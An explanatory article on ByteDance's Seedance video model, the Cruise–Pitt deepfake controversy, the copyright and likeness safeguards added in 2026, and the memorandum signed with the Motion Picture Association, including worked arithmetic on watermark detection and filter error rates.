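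On 20 February, five days after ByteDance's promise, the MPA wrote that its review of social media "continues to reveal examples" of clear infringement, according to Axios. Five days is very little time to build and test a new filter. Senators Blackburn and Welch called the pledge "a delay tactic" a month after it was made, in a letter that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published in *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*. ByteDance does not appear to have described any specific new safeguard by then.

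### How the checks work

ByteDance hasn't explained its filters in technical detail, but video services generally check a request before, during and after generation.

Checking the prompt takes the least computation. Software can compare its words with a list of protected names, and a language model can read the whole prompt to catch descriptions of a character that don't use the name. If Seedance 2.0 expands short prompts into long captions, as Seedance 1.0 did, the service can check the caption too. A list of names would have blocked Robinson's prompt if he typed "Tom Cruise" and "Brad Pitt".

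Checks on uploads can work in two ways. Face detection establishes only whether a picture contains a face. It needs no list of celebrities and protects private people too, but a service that blocks every real face also refuses users who want to appear in their own videos. Face recognition tries to establish whose face it is. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the service compares it with the embeddings of people it wants to protect:

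similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their lengths. If a is (0.6, 0.8) and b is (0.8, 0.6), both lengths are 1 and the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers. The company chooses a threshold, such as 0.7, and blocks anything that scores above it. The same method works for Darth Vader's helmet or a frame from a film.

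The service can also examine the finished video before the user receives it. Only this check covers everything the model has learned, whatever the user typed or uploaded. Most videos legitimately show invented people, so the check can't block all faces and needs a list of real people to protect. Cruise and Pitt would be on any sensible list, but a stunt performer or an actor with a few small roles probably wouldn't be. The check also has to include voices, because a filter that examined only the pictures could miss an imitation of Cruise's voice coming from someone else's mouth.

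### Visible and hidden marks

ByteDance now uses a visible watermark and two kinds of hidden mark. These can help people recognise where a video came from, but they don't prevent anyone from making one.

One of the hidden marks is Content Credentials, a signed record attached to the file. It follows C2PA, a standard developed by a group of technology and media companies. The record identifies the tool that made the video and includes a code calculated from the content. If someone changes the video, the code no longer matches. But many websites discard such records when they process an upload, so a missing record doesn't prove that a video is real.

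An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. A simple version makes some pixels slightly brighter and others slightly darker, in a secret pattern of +1s and −1s. To find it, a detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by the matching number in the pattern and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative results nearly cancel out. In a marked one they accumulate, and the strength of the signal is:

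signal ÷ noise = a × √n / σ

where a is the change in brightness, n is the number of pixels and σ is the ordinary variation in brightness. A 720p frame has 921,600 pixels, and the square root of that is 960. With a change of 1 and a variation of 20, the signal is 960 ÷ 20 = 48 times the noise, even though nobody could see the change. If compression weakened the pattern to a tenth of its strength, the ratio would still be 4.8, and chance would produce a result that high less than once in a million frames. Modern systems usually train a neural network to place and read the pattern. ByteDance hasn't identified its method or published a test of how well the mark survives.

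Marks would have made little difference to the first viewers of the Cruise–Pitt clip, because Robinson named Seedance in his caption. They would have been more useful on the copies that other accounts posted without that caption, provided X checked for them.

### Two kinds of error

Every filter misses some forbidden videos and blocks some harmless ones. The expected numbers are easy to calculate:

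missed = N × q × m

wrongly blocked = N × (1 − q) × f

N is the number of requests, q is the share that ask for something forbidden, m is the share of forbidden requests that the filter misses, and f is the share of harmless requests that it blocks.

CapCut reports more than 400 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026). Only paying customers got Seedance at first, so suppose that 1% of users, or 4 million people, each request one video a month, and that 2% of the requests are forbidden. That makes 80,000 forbidden requests and 3,920,000 harmless ones. The table shows what three invented settings of the filter would do:

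| Setting | Miss rate | False-block rate | Forbidden videos missed per month | Harmless videos blocked per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5% | 0.1% | 4,000 | 3,920 |
| Medium | 1% | 1% | 800 | 39,200 |
| Strict | 0.1% | 5% | 80 | 196,000 |

A filter that catches 99% of forbidden requests still lets 800 videos through every month. Most of them would attract no attention, but if each had a one in a thousand chance of spreading as widely as Robinson's did, the chance of at least one doing so in a month would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 55%. The strict setting lowers that chance to about 8%, but it also blocks harmless requests from almost 200,000 people, including parodists and actors who want to use their own faces.

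Combining checks lets fewer videos through. If a check on the finished video caught 90% of the 800 that passed the medium filter, 80 would remain. In practice the gain is often smaller, because a video that is hard for one filter to recognise tends to be hard for the next.

### The delayed release in March and April

ByteDance paused its planned global release in mid-March, according to Atlas Cloud (2026). OECD's *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026) dates the start of the international release through CapCut to 26 March. At first, only paying users in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam could use the model. The initial release excluded the United States and India, where ByteDance faced its most difficult regulatory problems.

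ByteDance also finally gave details of its safeguards at this point. It had hired an outside firm for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system break its own rules. It announced a block on generating videos from images or footage containing real faces, a block on copyrighted characters in CapCut, the three kinds of mark, and its own monitoring for infringement.

These measures answered the studios' complaints fairly directly. They were a poorer answer to the Cruise–Pitt clip, and their effect would have depended on how Robinson made it:

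| Safeguard announced in March | If he typed only the actors' names | If he uploaded footage of stuntmen |
|---|---|---|
| Block on real faces in uploads | No effect | Would probably have stopped him |
| Block on copyrighted characters | No effect, since the clip shows none | No effect |
| Watermarks and Content Credentials | Would have labelled the clip | Would have labelled the clip |
| Monitoring for infringement | Doubtful, because copyright doesn't cover faces | Doubtful, for the same reason |

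CapCut may also have rejected prompts that named celebrities, even though ByteDance didn't announce this. But if Robinson's account of the two-line prompt is complete, it is unclear whether any of the announced measures would have prevented his video.

The Next Web reported that testers could still get "likeness-adjacent" results, meaning figures who resemble a real person or protected character without quite matching them. A filter can't catch all of these because people don't agree on when a resemblance becomes a copy. A strict threshold would also block much lawful parody.

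ByteDance would have needed some of this marking technology even if no studio had complained. The European Union's AI Act was due to require machine-readable marks on AI output from August 2026, and China has required visible and embedded labels since September 2025.

The Next Web also suggested that ByteDance was unusually well placed to enforce its rules, because it builds the model, owns the editing app and controls TikTok. That advantage is smaller in the United States, where ByteDance gave up control of TikTok in January, and the company has no power over X, where Robinson posted the video.

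American users got access to Seedance 2.0 on 7 April, Atlas Cloud reported, 12 days after the first international release and three weeks after the two senators had demanded that ByteDance shut the model down. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* says the model was available through CapCut, the Dreamina website, ByteDance's cloud services and outside companies such as Higgsfield, but mentions blocks on real faces and copyrighted characters only for CapCut. Each service usually applies its own filters, so a request blocked in one app may be allowed in another that uses the same model.

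### Private talks and Seedance 2.5

ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) negotiated in private during the spring and early summer. The MPA's *Fostering Responsible Innovation* reports that ByteDance "has taken MPA feedback and implemented new guardrails" since the February letter, but doesn't list them. It adds that the MPA is still monitoring the service for infringement. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) cites the same page, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim.

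The MPA's account is still better evidence than ByteDance's, because the association had been the company's harshest critic and had lawyers looking for violations. But once it decided to make an agreement, it had a reason to describe the talks as a success. In July, Atlas Cloud described the situation as "a wall of watermarks, a politer model, and zero lawsuits", but it sells access to Seedance and wants customers to feel safe using it.

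ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. According to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights*, the company reportedly built the new protections into this model and its image generator, Seedream 5.0 Pro. In the Reuters report published by Business Standard as *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026), ByteDance claimed that newer versions had stronger protections, again without details.

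The new model accepts up to 50 reference files instead of 12, which makes false rejections more likely. If a filter wrongly rejects 1% of harmless files, a user who uploads 12 has about an 11% chance of at least one rejection, and a user who uploads 50 has about a 39% chance. A filter that was tolerable for casual users could therefore seriously annoy the professional filmmakers ByteDance wanted to attract.

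### The August study

Around 12 August the Hollywood trade publication Deadline reported research on whether the new protections worked. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* opens the report by saying that Seedance 2.5 was "successfully blocking efforts to steal Hollywood intellectual property". The Russian games site PlayGround.ru ran the story with a headline that listed deepfakes of Cruise and Pitt among the blocked material, and concluded that ByteDance seemed to have kept its promise.

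The finding about the two actors, if right, is the most important part of the study. The safeguards announced in March didn't clearly cover requests that only named a celebrity, so the finding would mean that ByteDance added a check for names later or already had one it hadn't publicised.

How much confidence the study deserves depends on its size, and WorldPing's summary doesn't name the researchers, the number of prompts or the models they compared. Suppose they tried n forbidden prompts and Seedance blocked all of them. The highest miss rate that would still give a perfect result at least 5% of the time is:

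m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Even with a perfect score on 20 prompts, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. With 100 prompts it could be as high as 3%, and the researchers would need about 1,000 to lower that limit to 0.3%. In the earlier example, a 3% miss rate would let 2,400 forbidden videos through each month.

A useful study would also include harmless prompts, since otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. It would test the same prompts in CapCut, Dreamina and ByteDance's cloud service. Researchers would need to repeat it because ByteDance can loosen or tighten a filter at any time without releasing a new model.

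### What the MPA and ByteDance agreed

The MPA and ByteDance announced their memorandum on Monday 17 August, less than three weeks after the launch of Seedance 2.5. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) reproduces most of the announcement, which describes "a shared framework to maintain strong guardrails" on generative video and image models such as Seedance and Seedream. The agreement is global and covers models offered by TikTok, its American joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina, "among others".

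Rivkin, who in February had accused ByteDance of infringement on a massive scale, now praised its "constructive engagement" over several months. He said the two sides were determined to "further fortify those guardrails". John Rogovin, the ByteDance general counsel who had received the MPA's letter, wrote in the company's statement that responsible AI innovation "goes hand in hand with meaningful protections for rightsholders" and promised further cooperation as the technology changes.

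The only definite commitments in the announcement are to maintain safeguards and to keep working together. Neither side appears to have published the memorandum itself, and Knapp noted that they hadn't readily shared specific details. The announcement doesn't explain:

- which films and characters the filters must recognise
- how many mistakes the MPA will tolerate, or who will measure them
- how quickly ByteDance must act on a complaint
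- how long the agreement lasts, and what happens if either side breaks it

It is reasonable to keep some of this private. A detailed account of the filters would help people evade them, and a list of protected characters would suggest that the rest were free to use. Publishing an error rate or the length of the agreement would carry much less risk.

World IP Review's *Hollywood studios group signs AI deal with ByteDance* called the deal the first of its kind. OpenAI had also tightened its rules for Sora 2 after complaints, but it did so through public promises and separate dealings with rights holders.

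### Does the memorandum bind anyone?

The memorandum may bind ByteDance and the MPA, but probably only loosely. Its title doesn't settle the question, and an American court would ask whether the two sides meant to create legal obligations and whether the terms were definite enough to enforce. According to MLex, the memorandum "commits the parties to continued cooperation". A judge would find it hard to decide whether either side had cooperated enough. The unpublished text could also contain specific promises that would be easy to enforce, such as removing a video within 24 hours.

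The studios, not the MPA, own the copyrights, and a trade association can't normally waive its members' right to sue unless they authorise it. The announcement doesn't mention a waiver. American law allows three years for a copyright claim, so the studios could probably sue over the videos of February 2026 until early 2029. The threat of a lawsuit may give ByteDance more reason to keep its filters working than the memorandum does. Companies outside the MPA, including the Japanese owners of *One Piece* and *Dragon Ball*, have no obvious rights under the agreement.

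### Training data and payment

The August announcement is about guardrails, which control what a model gives its users. It doesn't mention training data, although the MPA's February letter had accused ByteDance of training Seedance 2.0 on copyrighted works without permission, according to IIPLA. A filter can stop Seedance from delivering a video of SpongeBob without removing what the model learned from his cartoons.

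The MPA may have decided to settle the part of the dispute it could win quickly. Its members' claims about outputs were stronger than their claims about training, and a filter is much cheaper for ByteDance than building a new model without the disputed works. The memorandum could also cover training in a passage that neither side has published.

ByteDance doesn't seem to be paying for the films either. AskFuzz, a news aggregator that drew partly on the Los Angeles Times, describes the deal as a truce rather than a licence, with no payment to studios for their catalogues. The official announcement mentions only protections against the use of the studios' property. It doesn't support the different impression that Knapp's article could give by describing a framework for how the models "can pull from existing film and TV properties".

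### Are performers protected?

Performers gained less from the memorandum than from ByteDance's own product changes. In February ByteDance promised to protect both "intellectual property and likeness". The August announcement repeatedly mentions intellectual property and creative content but never likenesses, and SAG-AFTRA did not sign the memorandum. Nothing in the announcement commits ByteDance to preventing videos like the one of Cruise and Pitt, although the agreement may have that effect and a photo caption in World IP Review suggests that this is one of its aims.

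The block on real faces in uploads protects everyone, including actors, and the August study suggests that Seedance 2.5 also refuses requests for at least some stars. But ByteDance can change these rules when it likes. An actor who isn't famous enough to be on its list would have to find any video made of them, complain, and rely on the same uneven likeness laws as before.

### What has happened since August

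ByteDance and the major studios appear to have had no public dispute over Seedance between the August agreement and early December. This is mildly encouraging, because the MPA is still looking for infringement and objected quickly in February. However, the two sides now have a private channel for complaints, so the public might not hear about a failure unless it produced another famous clip.

On 16 November, ByteDance also made the 4K version of Seedance 2.5 generally available to business customers through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build the model into their own products. DoNews' *进剧组、入片场、登银幕*, a promotional article, reports that Chinese television dramas have used Seedance for scenes such as a mudslide, and that the German director Tom Tykwer is using version 2.5 to combine live acting with generated images.

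Filmmakers like these have good reasons to upload the faces of real actors who have agreed to take part. A complete block would make the model almost useless to them, so ByteDance needs a reliable way to verify an actor's consent. Its customers also need to apply the same rules in their own products. The MPA's announcement doesn't name the API among the covered services, though the phrase "among others" may include it.
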